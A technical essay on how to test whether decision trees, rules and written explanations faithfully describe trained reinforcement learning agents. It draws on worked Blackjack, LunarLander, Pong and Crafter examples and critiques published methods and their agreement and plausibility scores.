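Suppose a tree disagrees with the network in a fraction ε of the states the network visits. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why the tree can make as many as T²ε mistakes, rather than about Tε, when it plays a game of T steps. After its first mistake, the tree may reach states unlike any in its training data, where its answers are little better than guesses, and it may go on making mistakes until the end. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, with a probability of about ε at each, and can lead to mistakes in up to T steps.

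With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the simple estimate is 0.1 mistakes per game, and the upper limit is 10. If the tree could never recover from a first mistake, the average would be about 5, but in many tasks it can recover, which makes the average lower.

As a remedy, Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The network plays first, and a student policy (here, the tree) learns from its choices. Then the student plays, and the researcher records which action the network would have taken in each state the student reaches. The researcher adds these state-action pairs to the earlier ones, trains a new student on all of them, and repeats the cycle. In the corridor, the first round played by "always move right" would add hundreds of copies of the last square, each labelled "open the door".

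With DAgger, the expected loss of return grows in proportion to uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the states the students visit and u is the most return that one wrong action can lose if the network takes over immediately afterwards. u is small when the network can recover within a few steps, but it can be as large as T when a single error can ruin the rest of the game, and the loss then grows in proportion to T²ε again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query the expert for its action in any state.

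### VIPER: weighting states by the cost of an error

DAgger weights every disagreement equally, although some reduce the reward far more than others. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, prove that this can rank two policies in the wrong order. In their example, a line of squares has a large reward near the left end and a slightly smaller one at the right end. The best policy walks left and steps down at one particular square to collect the large reward. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the best policy only at that square but gets no reward, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere and gets nearly the full reward.

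Their proposal rests on an exact relation between mistakes and return. Let Q(s, a) be the true expected return for taking action a in state s and following the network's policy from then on, and let V(s) be the same quantity when the network also chooses the first action. Then

return lost by the tree = Σₜ E[V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, tree(sₜ))],

where the average E is over states from the tree's own games. Each term is the price of the tree's choice at step t, which is zero wherever the tree agrees with the network. The formula shows that return depends on where the tree goes and on how much its errors cost there, and not on how many errors it makes.

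Their algorithm, VIPER, collects states in the same way as DAgger. Before training each tree, it resamples the data so that a state appears more often the more the worst action would cost there:

weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

On a Blackjack hand of 21 without a usable ace, sticking nearly always wins and hitting always loses, so the weight is close to 2, the largest possible. On a hand of 16 against a dealer's ten, hitting and sticking are worth almost the same, so the weight is close to 0. In practice, the weights are computed from the network's own Q-value estimates, so errors in the estimates for a state also make its weight wrong.

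The weighting made the trees much smaller. For the Atari game Pong, with the positions and speeds of ball and paddle as inputs, VIPER needed 769 nodes (questions and leaves together) to match the network's perfect score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967. In cart-pole, a standard task where a moving cart must keep a pole upright, a tree with one question and two leaves earned the full reward. But *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that VIPER produces poor policies when no tree approximates the network well.

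Bastani and colleagues wanted policies that play well and that a computer can prove safe, and VIPER's weights are less suitable for explaining the network. For example, a network might hit on 16 against a dealer's ten but stick on 15, with almost no effect on its return. VIPER's tree may leave out this quirk because reproducing it would barely change the tree's return, but the tree would then misdescribe the network in the states where the network behaves unusually.

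A symbolic policy can earn the same return as a network in tests and still fail where the network succeeds. In one experiment with a simplified version of Pong, the network and a 31-node tree both earned the maximum return in tests of 50 games. The researchers then used a theorem prover to check every possible starting position and found that the tree could lose. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the tree's paddle could move back and forth and miss it, while the network did not fail in that situation.

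### Agreement and return side by side

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, report both scores for three kinds of *surrogate*, a simple model that stands in for the network. They trained agents for two Atari games and LunarLander with DQN and two other algorithms, PPO and A2C, which train a network to output a probability for each action. They recorded the states each network visited and the actions it took, and fitted the following surrogates to these pairs:

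- a decision tree
- logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each action and picks the action with the highest total
- linear regression, which predicts the action's number and rounds it to the nearest whole one

In LunarLander, the surrogates earned these shares of the network's return:

| Network trained with | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
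|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1471.0% |

Linear regression fails partly because the numbering of actions is arbitrary. Action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine, so the regression predicts "main" for a state halfway between "left" and "right". Qian and colleagues add that the regression's errors accumulate over a game until the lander crashes.

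The DQN row is the most informative because the paper also gives the action agreement for two of its surrogates. The tree agreed with the network more often than logistic regression did (78.0% of states against 73.0%) but played far worse, earning less than half the network's return while logistic regression earned almost twice that return. All the training data came from the network's own games, as in the procedure that Ross and colleagues warn about, so the tree may have drifted into states it had never seen. Its errors may also have fallen in more critical states. The return percentages need some care, since a small difference in points becomes a large percentage when the network's own return is low.

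Qian and colleagues respond by treating return as the main measure and agreement as a secondary one. That makes sense if the surrogate is going to replace the network, but agreement should come first when judging an explanation. A model that earns twice the network's return must be doing something the network doesn't do, and here it chose a different action in 27% of states. They argue that their surrogates reflect the agent's actual behaviour because every training label is an action the network took. But a surrogate can still fit those labels poorly, and the tree failed to match the network's action in 22% of states.

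The Atari results show why agreement, like Jaccard similarity, needs a baseline. The A2C network for Ms. Pac-Man chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states. Any surrogate fitted to those states would match the network perfectly, and the fitted tree was a single leaf. More generally, if a network takes one action in 70% of the tested states, a policy that always takes that action agrees with it that often. Qian and colleagues rightly set these runs aside as uninformative.

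The paper cuts its printed trees down to three levels of questions to make them legible, but the scores are for the full trees.

### Rules that cover only some states

A symbolic account does not have to give an action for every state. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) extract separate rules from Q-networks that play Pac-Man or drive on simulated roads. Their method, LEGIBLE, produces positive rules for actions the network takes and negative rules for actions it avoids (those with the lowest Q-value). One negative rule for Pac-Man is "don't go north if there is a wall to the north".

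They recorded 600 games for each network and kept only rules with an accuracy of at least 0.9 and a coverage of at least 0.01. Accuracy is how often a rule is right when it applies, and coverage is how often it applies. Readers need both numbers because a rule that is always right but applies in only 1% of states leaves the other 99% unexplained, and a high average accuracy over many such rules would not change that.

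Tappler and colleagues then used the rules to improve the agents. They rotated each Pac-Man rule to cover the other three directions and forced the agent to obey the extended rules during play. In the original-size level with capsules, a selection of these rule sets raised the average return from 1,590.5 to 2,013.6. Training the network for twice as long did not raise the return.

These gains are evidence that the extended rules do not accurately describe the network, because enforcing rules it already obeyed would have changed nothing. The researchers agree, and treat each improvement as a sign of a weakness where the network learned what to do in one situation but not in its mirror image.

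### Scoring an explanation by its predictions

A program can compare the actions output by a tree or a rule with the network's, but someone first has to work out what an explanation in ordinary language predicts. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) use a language model for this in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*. They trained three Q-networks to play Crafter, an open-world game, with different rewards: one for finding diamonds, one for hoarding items, and one with a penalty for attacking monsters. Various systems then explained the networks' decisions in 41 scenarios.

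To score an explanation, the evaluating language model writes five tests. In each, it proposes a change to the state and uses the explanation to predict which action the network would then take. The researchers make the change and run the network. The score is the share of predictions that match the network's actual choices, so it does not depend on the evaluator's opinion of the explanation.

Explanations from a language model with no access to the network scored 0.14, although they received 0.99 for fluency. The strongest existing method scored 0.20, and the researchers' method, FAX, scored 0.46. FAX drafts an explanation, splits it into claims, tests doubtful ones by changing the state and running the network, and removes or rewrites those that fail. When the researchers replaced these tests with an instruction to reflect on the draft, the score was 0.18, so rewriting alone did not produce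 the gain. However, they did not give the other systems the same number of extra network runs without aiming them at particular claims, so some of FAX's advantage may come from having more data.

This kind of score can distinguish policies that look the same from a single decision. In one example, two of the networks choose the same action in the same state but have learned different decision rules. An explanation that fits both equally well will fail when a change to the state makes them act differently.

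Kim and colleagues acknowledge that, because each explanation generates its own tests, one that describes a few simple behaviours may get easier tests than one that describes a broad strategy. "The agent sleeps when its energy is very low" might pass all five and leave out nearly everything the agent does. They therefore also report how informative the explanations are. FAX scored 0.90 on this measure, the same as the version without verification, which suggests that its higher test score was not due to its explanations claiming less, although a language model gave these ratings too. The researchers suggest adding a fixed set of test states for all explanations, which would be a stronger safeguard.

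Knowledge of the task can also inflate the score. On three well-known datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, the language model with no access to the classifiers scored 0.74, compared with 0.70 for FAX and 0.5 for guessing, because it could predict what a sensible classifier would do. When the researchers removed each classifier's most important feature and retrained it, the language model's score fell to 0.60 in the paper's table, or 0.68 in its text, while FAX scored 0.71. The language model's first score therefore at least partly measured correctness about the task.

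### Same actions, different mechanisms

Disagreement can refute a symbolic policy. If the policy hits on 17 and the network sticks, the policy is wrong about the network in that state, however the network works inside. Agreement is much weaker evidence. It covers only the states tested, and even a check of all 280 Blackjack states could not distinguish the earlier networks A and B, although one detects high hands and the other detects low hands.

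Comparing Q-values instead of actions would not solve this. Replacing neuron 28 in the Blackjack network with two copies, each with the same inputs but half the outgoing weights, would leave every Q-value unchanged. The score of every tree, rule or written explanation tested against the network's behaviour would also stay the same. But in state (20, 9, 0), switching off one copy would reduce the push toward sticking by only 0.22, compared with 0.44 for the original neuron, which could change whether the agent hits or sticks.

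## Comparison with known answers in small environments

In a small enough game, a computer can work out the best action in every state. Researchers can compare those actions with the network's choices and with a symbolic account's description of the network's behaviour. Jiang and colleagues give this as a reason for testing their method on Blackjack and LunarLander, where they say explanations can be checked against "established optimal policies". But a trained network may not follow the optimal policy, so an explanation that matches that policy may still misdescribe the network.

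### Computing the optimal policy

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state. *Dynamic programming* finds an optimal policy by solving the last decisions first and reusing the results for earlier ones. Blackjack suits this method because every card either raises the player's sum or turns a usable ace from an 11 into a 1, so a hand never returns to an earlier state. *Optimal Blackjack Betting Strategies Through Dynamic Programming and Expected Utility Theory* (2025) organises the exact calculation for casino play in a similar way, grouping hands into levels by number of cards.

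Solowiej (2008), in *Finding Blackjack's Optimal Strategy in Real-time and Player's Expected Win*, gives the two formulas that matter here. For a player with sum p:

stick(p) = P(dealer goes over 21) + P(dealer ends below p) − P(dealer ends above p)

hit(p) = Σ P(card) · value(new hand)

The new hand is worth −1 if it is over 21. Otherwise it is worth the larger of its values for sticking and hitting. Gymnasium's deck never runs out, so each of the thirteen ranks always has a 1/13 probability of being drawn.

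Guo's *Optimizing Blackjack Playing Strategy with “Lucky Bucks”* lists the probability of each final total for a dealer showing a nine, assuming an infinite deck. The probability is 0.120 each for 17, 18 and 20, 0.351 for 19, and 0.228 for going over 21. The table also prints 0.120 for 21, but this must be a misprint, because the row would then add up to 1.06. The correct figure is 0.061.

A player who sticks on 20 ties with a dealer's 20, loses to 21 and beats every other result, so sticking is worth 0.120 + 0.120 + 0.351 + 0.228 − 0.061 = 0.76. If the player hits without a usable ace, an ace makes 21, which is worth 0.94, and every other card loses. Hitting is therefore worth (0.94 − 12)/13 = −0.85.

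On 16 or less, sticking wins only if the dealer goes over 21, so it is worth 0.228 − 0.772 = −0.54 for all of these sums. The values for hitting come from working downwards. Hitting on 16 is worth −0.51. From 15, an ace leads to that 16, the cards from 2 to 6 lead to sums of 17 to 21, and the other seven ranks lose:

hit(15) = (−0.51 − 0.42 − 0.18 + 0.29 + 0.76 + 0.94 − 7)/13 = −0.47

The calculation for 14 then uses the result for 15, and so on down. The table gives the values for the six states for which Jiang and colleagues published the network's action after changing a hand or the dealer's card. None of these hands has a usable ace.

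| Player's sum | Dealer's card | Sticking is worth | Hitting is worth | Best action | Network's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 0.76 | −0.85 | Stick | Stick |
| 17 | 9 | −0.42 | −0.55 | Stick | Stick |
| 15 | 9 | −0.54 | −0.47 | Hit | Hit |
| 14 | 9 | −0.54 | −0.43 | Hit | Hit |
| 6 | 9 | −0.54 | −0.29 | Hit | Hit |
| 15 | 5 | −0.17 | −0.39 | Stick | Stick |

Repeating the calculation for every dealer card gives the whole optimal policy:

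- Without a usable ace, stick on 17 or more, on 13 to 16 if the dealer shows 2 to 6, and on 12 if the dealer shows 4 to 6. Otherwise hit.
- With a usable ace, stick on 19 or more, and on 18 if the dealer shows 2 to 8. Otherwise hit.

This policy sticks in 110 of the 280 states and hits in the other 170. Guo's chart is for a version of the game that also allows doubling the bet and splitting pairs, and it matches this policy wherever the chart's move is to hit or stick. The rule "stick on 17 or more, otherwise hit" differs from the optimal policy in 36 states and matches it in the other 87%.

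### Comparing account, network and optimum

With only 280 states, nobody needs to sample. A program can list the account's action, the network's action and the optimal action in every state, and the count has no sampling error. With two possible actions, there are four patterns:

| Pattern | What it shows about the account |
|---|---|
| All three agree | It is right here, but so is a copy of the textbook |
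| Account and network agree, optimum differs | It has captured a habit of the network |
| Account and optimum agree, network differs | It describes good play instead of this network |
| Network and optimum agree, account differs | It is wrong about both the network and the game |

Suppose a Blackjack network departs from the optimal policy in 14 of 280 states: it sticks on 17 with a usable ace (10 states), and it hits on 16 without one when the dealer shows 2 to 5 (4 states). Someone who never looked at the network could present the optimal policy as an account of it. That account would match the network's action in the other 266 states, or 95%, and would miss both of the network's errors. A different account might describe both errors correctly but be wrong in 14 other states. It would also score 95%, but only this second account contains any information about the network beyond the fact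 that it plays Blackjack well.

Both accounts correctly predict 266 of the network's 280 actions, but they differ once the states are split by whether the network plays optimally. In the 14 states where the network errs, the textbook copy predicts none of its actions and the second account predicts all of them. In the 266 states where the network plays optimally, the textbook copy predicts every action and the second account predicts 252. A researcher needs both figures, since an account that always predicted the wrong move would also identify every error.

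Agreement between an account and a network becomes weaker evidence for the account as the network plays better. If the account matches the optimum in a share a of states and the network matches it in a share b, the two must agree in at least a + b − 1. For example, the rule "stick on 17 or more" matches the optimum in 87% of states, so it must agree with a network that is optimal in 95% of states in at least 82% of them. An account's agreement with the optimum therefore supports it only in states where the network plays optimally, and even there the optimal strategy from a textbook would predict the same actions.

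The score also depends on which states are listed. *blackjack.c*, a program for the textbook version of the game, leaves out hands below 12 because another card can't take the player over 21, so the right action is obvious. With the remaining 200 states, the invented network's 14 errors would put the textbook copy's score at 93%. Including the 80 easy states raises it to 95%. The smaller list would also leave out every state covered by the formula for neuron 13, "the sum is 6 to 10".

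### How trained agents depart from the optimum

Real agents have such habits. *Learning to Play Blackjack* (2026) describes a DQN trained on a version of the game with doubling and splitting. The network mostly hit below 12 and mostly stood from 12 up, and the dealer's card made little difference. In Gymnasium's game, a network that always followed this rule would differ from the optimal policy in 27 of the 180 states without a usable ace. A copy of the optimal policy would predict 85% of the network's actions in those 180 states, even though the policy depends on the dealer's card and the network ignores it.

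Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, watched habits like this appear and disappear during training. Their agent moves through a grid to find a piece of cheese, which was in the top-left corner in about a third of the games and anywhere on the grid in the rest. At first, the agent moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Next, it headed for the top-left region and passed through the cheese on the way if it could. In the third stage, it went straight to the cheese.

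Researchers could test an explanation method on copies of the network saved at each of the three stages. The account "it moves towards the cheese" describes the task equally well at every stage but is true only of the last copy. A method that gave this account for all three copies would be describing the task rather than the network.

The reference policy needs checking too. *Variations on the Reinforcement Learning performance of Blackjack* (2023) reports that a program learned a table of Q-values over ten million games, and that its choices matched a standard strategy table in 64.78% of cases. The program used a discount factor of 0.1, so a reward one step later counted for only a tenth as much, which can change which action is best. For example, in Gymnasium's game, when the player has 16 without a usable ace against a nine, hitting is better than sticking without discounting (−0.51 against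 −0.54). With a discount factor of 0.1, the value of hitting falls to −0.60, because it still risks an immediate loss but gets little credit for later wins. Sticking is then the better action under the agent's training objective, but it would be counted as an error under the standard table.

Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, compared ordinary networks with a Blackjack table from Sutton and Barto's textbook. The networks chose a different action from the table in 15.87% of states but earned a higher average return (−0.045 compared with −0.050, with standard errors of 0.001 or less). No policy can have a higher expected return than an optimal one, so either the table was not optimal under the rules of the test or the two evaluations differed in some other way. In either case, the 15.87% can't be treated as the networks' error rate.

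### Ties between actions

Sometimes more than one action is best. In the earlier example of an empty room of 7 by 7 squares with the exit in the top right corner, moving up and moving right are equally good on 36 of the 48 squares other than the exit, so there are 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, optimal policies that choose one action per square. A program that solves the room will print one of them, often determined by the order in which it happens to list the actions, so agreement with that particular policy means very little.

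A fair comparison counts the network's action as optimal if it is any of the best actions in that state. The 36 tied squares, like the network's errors, are useful for testing an account because knowing the task doesn't help predict what the network does in those cases. If an account correctly predicts that the agent goes right along the bottom row before turning up, it has captured something about the agent.

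Some decisions in blackjack are nearly tied. On a 12 without a usable ace against a dealer's four, sticking is worth −0.211 and hitting −0.214. On a 16 against a ten, hitting is better by about 0.006. Dynamic programming gives the exact values, but it needs the probability of every card and outcome. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) solve the game by averaging the results of simulated hands, starting each from a random state and action so that every combination comes up. IntroRL's *Chapter 5 Monte Carlo*, a programming tutorial, reproduces their policy. Because the two values for a 12 against a four are so close, this kind of method needs about 1.2 million games for each action before the difference reaches two standard errors.

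A DQN also learns from sampled games, so when actions have nearly equal value, its choice between them may be little more than an accident of training. A faithful account still has to include that choice.

### Checking Jiang and colleagues' account

Jiang and colleagues report that their agents achieved "near-optimal performance" but give no state-by-state comparison with an optimal policy. LunarLander has no exact table to compare with, because dynamic programming would have to divide the continuous features into a grid and solve only an approximation of the game.

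In Blackjack, the network's published actions are optimal in all six states in the table above, so an account copied from a strategy guide would have predicted all of them. This is good evidence that the network plays sensibly in those states, but it can't show that the neuron formulas predict its actions better than general knowledge of Blackjack would. A stronger test would use states where the network plays suboptimally, if there are any, and check whether the formulas and weights explain why.

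The optimal policy also has no neurons, so it can't show whether neuron 28 should fire on 17 or on 16, or whether the network needs such a neuron at all. But it can test the claims about the game that people attach to a neuron, and here it reveals two problems.

Jiang and colleagues are wrong about what neuron 60 is for. They describe it as lowering the Q-values in "almost-lost situations", namely hands of 20 or 21 without a usable ace against a dealer's ten. But these are among the better positions in the game, with sticking worth 0.43 on 20 and 0.89 on 21. The neuron's weights do lower both Q-values, as they say, and they lower the value of hitting more than that of sticking, which is the right direction. The formula may also be correct.

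Neuron 17 has the formula "the dealer shows 7, 8, 9 or 10", and Jiang and colleagues label it "Dealer Strong". An ace is the strongest card a dealer can show, and the optimal policy hits on 12 to 16 against an ace, as it does against a 7 or a 10. The formula omits the ace, although the limit of five concepts left room for it. Adding the ace would have raised the Jaccard similarity above 0.89 if the neuron fired in more than about 47% of the sampled states where the dealer shows an ace. So if the search tried that addition, as it should have, the neuron fails to fire in more than half of those states.

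This may be because Gymnasium represents the dealer's ace as 1, at the opposite end of the scale from 10, so a neuron that responds to large card numbers would miss it. "The dealer's card is a large number" may therefore be more accurate than "the dealer is strong". A useful state to check is a 15 against an ace, where hitting is better than sticking (−0.61 versus −0.77). If the network hits there, something other than neuron 17 may be responsible.

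Exact values also help to judge how much of a decision one neuron explains. On a 20 against a nine, sticking is worth 1.61 more than hitting. Neuron 28's push toward sticking is just over a quarter of that. If the network's Q-values are accurate, the other neurons and the biases must supply the remaining 1.2 or so, and the agent would still stick if neuron 28 alone were removed. On a 15 against a nine, the difference is only 0.07, so a small change in one neuron could reverse the action.

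### Many mechanisms for one correct answer

Even if a network were optimal in all 280 states, we still wouldn't know its mechanism, as with the earlier networks A and B. Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, show how many mechanisms can produce one simple behaviour. They studied finite automata, which are tiny machines that read a string one symbol at a time and move between a few internal states. The task was to accept a string if it contained an A or a 0. They had 38,019 different five-state automata that gave the right answer on every test string.

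In some of these machines, accepted and rejected strings pass through separate intermediate states, so one state effectively means that the machine has found an A or a 0. In others, both kinds of string pass through the same intermediate states, and no state has that meaning. An account that gives a state this meaning fits the task equally well in both cases but correctly describes only the first kind of machine.

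Snikkers and colleagues could test an interpretability method called susceptibilities on these automata because every transition is written down. The method uses noisy versions of a machine, which sometimes misread their instructions, and measures how the estimated error associated with one transition changes when a particular input string becomes slightly more common. The measurements form a matrix with a row for each string and a column for each transition. The researchers proved that if a machine has separate paths, certain blocks of this matrix have rank at most 2, meaning that every row in a block is a combination of the same two patterns. In the automata they tested, every machine whose blocks had such low rank also had separate paths. The method therefore recovered structure that could not be inferred from the machines' answers.

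### Networks with rules built in

An optimal policy gives a known answer about the game but not about how a network chooses its actions. To test claims about mechanism, researchers need networks whose mechanism they know, and one way to get them is to build them from logic.

Baugh and colleagues' neural DNF-MT does this with two layers. The first computes *and*, the second computes *or*, and together they can express any rule made of yes-or-no facts. Inputs are +1 for true and −1 for false. Each node takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias and squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1 with a function called tanh. The bias comes from the weights:

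β = δ · (max|wᵢ| − Σ|wᵢ|), with δ = 1 for *and*, and δ = −1 for *or*

With three inputs and weights of 6, an *and* node has a bias of 6 − 18 = −12. If all three inputs are true, the total is 18 − 12 = 6, and the output is almost exactly 1. If one input is false, the total is 6 − 12 = −6, and the output is almost exactly −1. With the bias reversed to +12, the same node gives 1 when at least one input is true.

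During training, the weights can take any value. Afterwards, Baugh and colleagues remove connections that make little or no difference and set every remaining weight to −6, 0 or 6, a step they call thresholding. For a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, they threshold both layers. They prove that a network thresholded this way and its logic program give the same truth values for every input, and that each can be translated into the other, so the program is faithful to the thresholded network by construction.

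The proof doesn't cover the step from the trained network to the thresholded one. In one example, the node for a robot's fourth action has weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33, so the third input matters far more than the others. In one state the node's output is −0.86, which means the action shouldn't be taken. Thresholding gives all three inputs the same weight, which changes the output to 1, so the program recommends two actions at once.

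The same step changed the agents' behaviour in Blackjack, where Baugh and colleagues extracted programs that give a probability for each action. The trained logic networks differed from the textbook table in 20.66% of states, and the extracted programs in 27.92%. When the agents chose actions according to these probabilities, the average return fell from −0.068 to −0.099. Each program matched the processed network's probabilities to three decimal places, so nearly all the decline happened before the translation into rules.

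The programs' faithfulness to the original networks remains largely unknown, because these figures measure how much each differs from the table, not from each other. If a network differs from a reference in 20.66% of states and a program differs from it in 27.92%, the network and program can differ from each other in anywhere from 7% to 49% of states. Comparing their preferred actions in all 280 states would give the actual figure.

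Editing the rules is a more demanding test. In a grid task called Door Corridor, an agent turns right and then opens and passes through three doors to reach a goal. Of 32 trained networks, 26 finished the task, and 25 of those could be turned into working programs. Baugh and colleagues then created two new tasks in which the agent had to use its "toggle" action at the goal instead of just moving there. In one it had to do this while facing the goal, and in the other while standing on it. They rewrote a few rules in one program and converted the result back into a network. The edited network completed both new tasks in the fewest possible steps without retraining, whereas an ordinary network trained on the original task failed both. The rules control the behaviour here, since editing them changed it as intended.

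This agent's encoder is still an ordinary network. It turns the agent's view of the grid into the yes-or-no facts that the rules use. The researchers work out what each fact means afterwards and call the result "a possible set of definitions". The rule "go forward if fact 2 holds" may be exact even if fact 2 doesn't quite mean "there is a wall in the top right corner".

Rules can also be the mechanism of one agent while only approximating another. *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) uses a trained network to guide the search for rules such as "go right if the key is to the right and the agent doesn't have it". Rules score well if they favour the actions the network favours. A second stage then adjusts the weights of the rules to increase the return, without requiring them to stay close to the network.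 The finished rules choose the new agent's actions, but they do not explain the network that guided the search.

### Testing the tests

Researchers who study language models have built benchmarks from networks with known mechanisms. Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Compiled weights don't closely resemble trained ones, so InterpBench (Gupta et al., 2024) uses networks trained in the ordinary way, but with an added penalty that pushes their internal steps to match a chosen algorithm. An interpretability method fails on such a network if it reports a different algorithm.

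A similar test for Blackjack would be easy to build. One neuron would compute max(0, sum − 16), which is positive only on 17 or more, and have a weight of 1 to sticking and 0 to hitting. With a bias of 0.5 for hitting and 0 for sticking, the network sticks on 17 or more and hits otherwise. A second neuron would compute the same value but have equal weights to both actions. Jiang and colleagues' search should return the same formula for both neurons, with a perfect score of 1, although the second has no effect on the action. The test could also include a deliberate mistake, such as hitting on 18 when the dealer shows a three, to see whether a method finds it.

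Failing on a network this simple would be strong evidence against a method, but passing is weaker evidence that it will work on an ordinary agent, because built-in rules are unusually tidy. Each has its own node, the facts are already separate, and the weights are often the same size. Ordinary training produces none of these properties. Jiang and colleagues found that formulas fitted neurons less well as networks grew wider, and thresholding in neural DNF-MT failed precisely when a node depended on a delicate balance between its weights. A more realistic benchmark would train the Blackjack network normally while embedding the known rule among its 64 neurons, then repeat the test with the rule spread across several of them.

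## Why agreement with human intuition is weak evidence

Most trained agents have neither a table of optimal actions nor a known mechanism to compare an account with. Researchers therefore often use an easier test, which is whether the account makes sense to people. Jiang and colleagues write that their explanations align with human intuition, and they present this as a strength of their method. Such agreement is weaker evidence the more often people would also accept a false account.

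### The argument in numbers

Bayes' rule gives the exact relation:

odds that a plausible account is faithful = odds before anyone read it × L

L = P(plausible | faithful) / P(plausible | unfaithful)

The likelihood ratio, L, is the share of faithful accounts that people find plausible divided by the share of unfaithful accounts that they find plausible. Suppose half of a method's accounts are faithful, and people find 90% of those plausible. If they also find 9% of the unfaithful accounts plausible, L is 10, and a plausible account has a 91% chance of being faithful. If they find 75% of the unfaithful accounts plausible, L is 1.2, and the chance is 55%, barely above the initial 50%.

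L can also be below 1. An accurate description of a network that behaves strangely will itself seem strange, so people may reject it. If half the accounts are faithful, and people accept 60% of those and 75% of the unfaithful ones, L is 0.8 and an account they accept has only a 44% chance of being faithful.

Asking more people doesn't help much. People who know the same game will find the same explanations convincing, so their judgements are far from independent. If ten judgements were independent, each with an L of 1.2, their combined L would be about 6.2, which is respectable evidence.

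### Why unfaithful accounts sound sensible

Agreement with intuition is weak evidence partly because the researchers supplied only familiar concepts, so every formula for the Blackjack network is about the player's sum, the dealer's card or the ace. Players can make sense of almost any range of these. With a sum of 12 to 16, another card may take the hand over 21. With 4 to 8, the player can safely take a card. A dealer showing 2 to 6 is weak. Any of these ranges would have sounded as sensible for neuron 17 as the one the search returned, "the dealer shows 7 to 10".

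Selection also favours accounts that read well. The limit of five concepts removes long, messy formulas. Jiang and colleagues also picked a small network because its neurons matched formulas well, and the revised paper gives no rule for choosing which five of the network's 64 neurons to present. If every formula were unfaithful but 20% happened to read well, about 13 neurons would still have formulas that read well, more than the five presented.

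People also base their explanations on what they know about the task, so "landing detector" sounds right for LunarLander's neuron 19 whichever of its two conflicting formulas is used.

Finally, agents often succeed by taking shortcuts. In the platform game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When di Langosco and colleagues moved it, the agents ran to the end of the level without collecting it. Anyone who watched the training games would have thought it sounded right to say that the agent goes for the coin, even though that explanation was wrong.

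### Labels for intervals

Jiang and colleagues' LunarLander labels show how easily a sensible phrase can replace what a formula actually covers. They describe several of the intervals for continuous features in words:

| Label | What it covers |
|---|---|
| "Far-left region" | Horizontal position below −0.02 |
| "Slow descent" | Vertical velocity from −0.66 to −0.48 |
| "Stable hovering" | Vertical velocity from −0.48 to 0.07 |
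| "High altitude" | Height above 0.91 in the text, above 1.37 according to the table of cut points |
| "Low altitude" | Height up to 0.52 in one passage, up to 0.91 in another |

The landing pad is at position 0 in the source code of Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, and the game ends when the craft goes past 1, according to Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* page. The "far-left region" therefore covers 98% of the left half of the screen, including places almost directly above the middle of the pad, so "left of centre" would be an accurate description.

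"Stable hovering" includes a craft falling at 0.4, which would drop from a height of 1.2 to the ground in about three seconds. Other agents may well distinguish between states that this label groups together. Qian and colleagues' decision tree for a LunarLander agent trained with PPO first splits on whether the vertical velocity is −0.05 or lower.

Jiang and colleagues say that their cuts "align well with human intuition", and give the vertical velocities as their example. The four ranges are named, in order, "fast descent", "slow descent", "stable hovering" and "ascent". These names would have sounded equally natural if the cuts had been at −1, −0.3 and 0.1, so they provide almost no evidence that the cuts are in the right places.

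The label for neuron 41 conflicts with its own formula. The formula holds if at least one of the following is true:

- The height is in the top interval.
- The horizontal velocity is above 0.48.
- The right leg is off the ground, and either the angular velocity is in the lowest interval (0 or less) or the horizontal velocity is between −0.34 and 0.48.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the neuron monitors a "high-energy" state, with the craft high up or moving fast. But the formula is true for a craft hanging motionless just above the ground, which has very little potential or kinetic energy, and false for a craft at medium height moving quickly to the left with a positive angular velocity. The neuron's Jaccard similarity of 0.999 applies to the formula, not to the "high-energy" description.

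The Blackjack labels have similar problems. The "safe" hands that neuron 28 supposedly identifies include a 17, which loses 0.42 per hand on average if the player sticks against a dealer's nine. Jiang and colleagues also write that the neurons match "standard card counting strategies". Card counters track the cards already dealt to estimate which ones remain. This doesn't work with the game's infinite deck, as Gymnasium's *Solving Blackjack with Tabular Q-Learning* points out, and the network's input contains no record of earlier cards. The formulas resemble what players call basic strategy, which depends only on the cards on the table.

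The formulas themselves may still be correct. But each label adds a claim that no matching score has tested, and someone who reads only the labels can't notice the errors.

### A Pong agent that watched the wrong paddle

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where the sensible account of an agent was wrong and a strange one was right. The researchers built agents called SCoBots that people can inspect. A SCoBot receives a list of the objects on the screen, computes relations between them such as distances and speeds, and chooses its action with a decision tree. To obtain the tree, the researchers train a small network and apply VIPER to it.

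In Pong, the tree seemed to base its decisions on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. An agent can do well this way, even though the strategy looks absurd to people who have played the game. The game's program makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay, so its height closely tracks the ball's. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded positions every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996 between the two heights.

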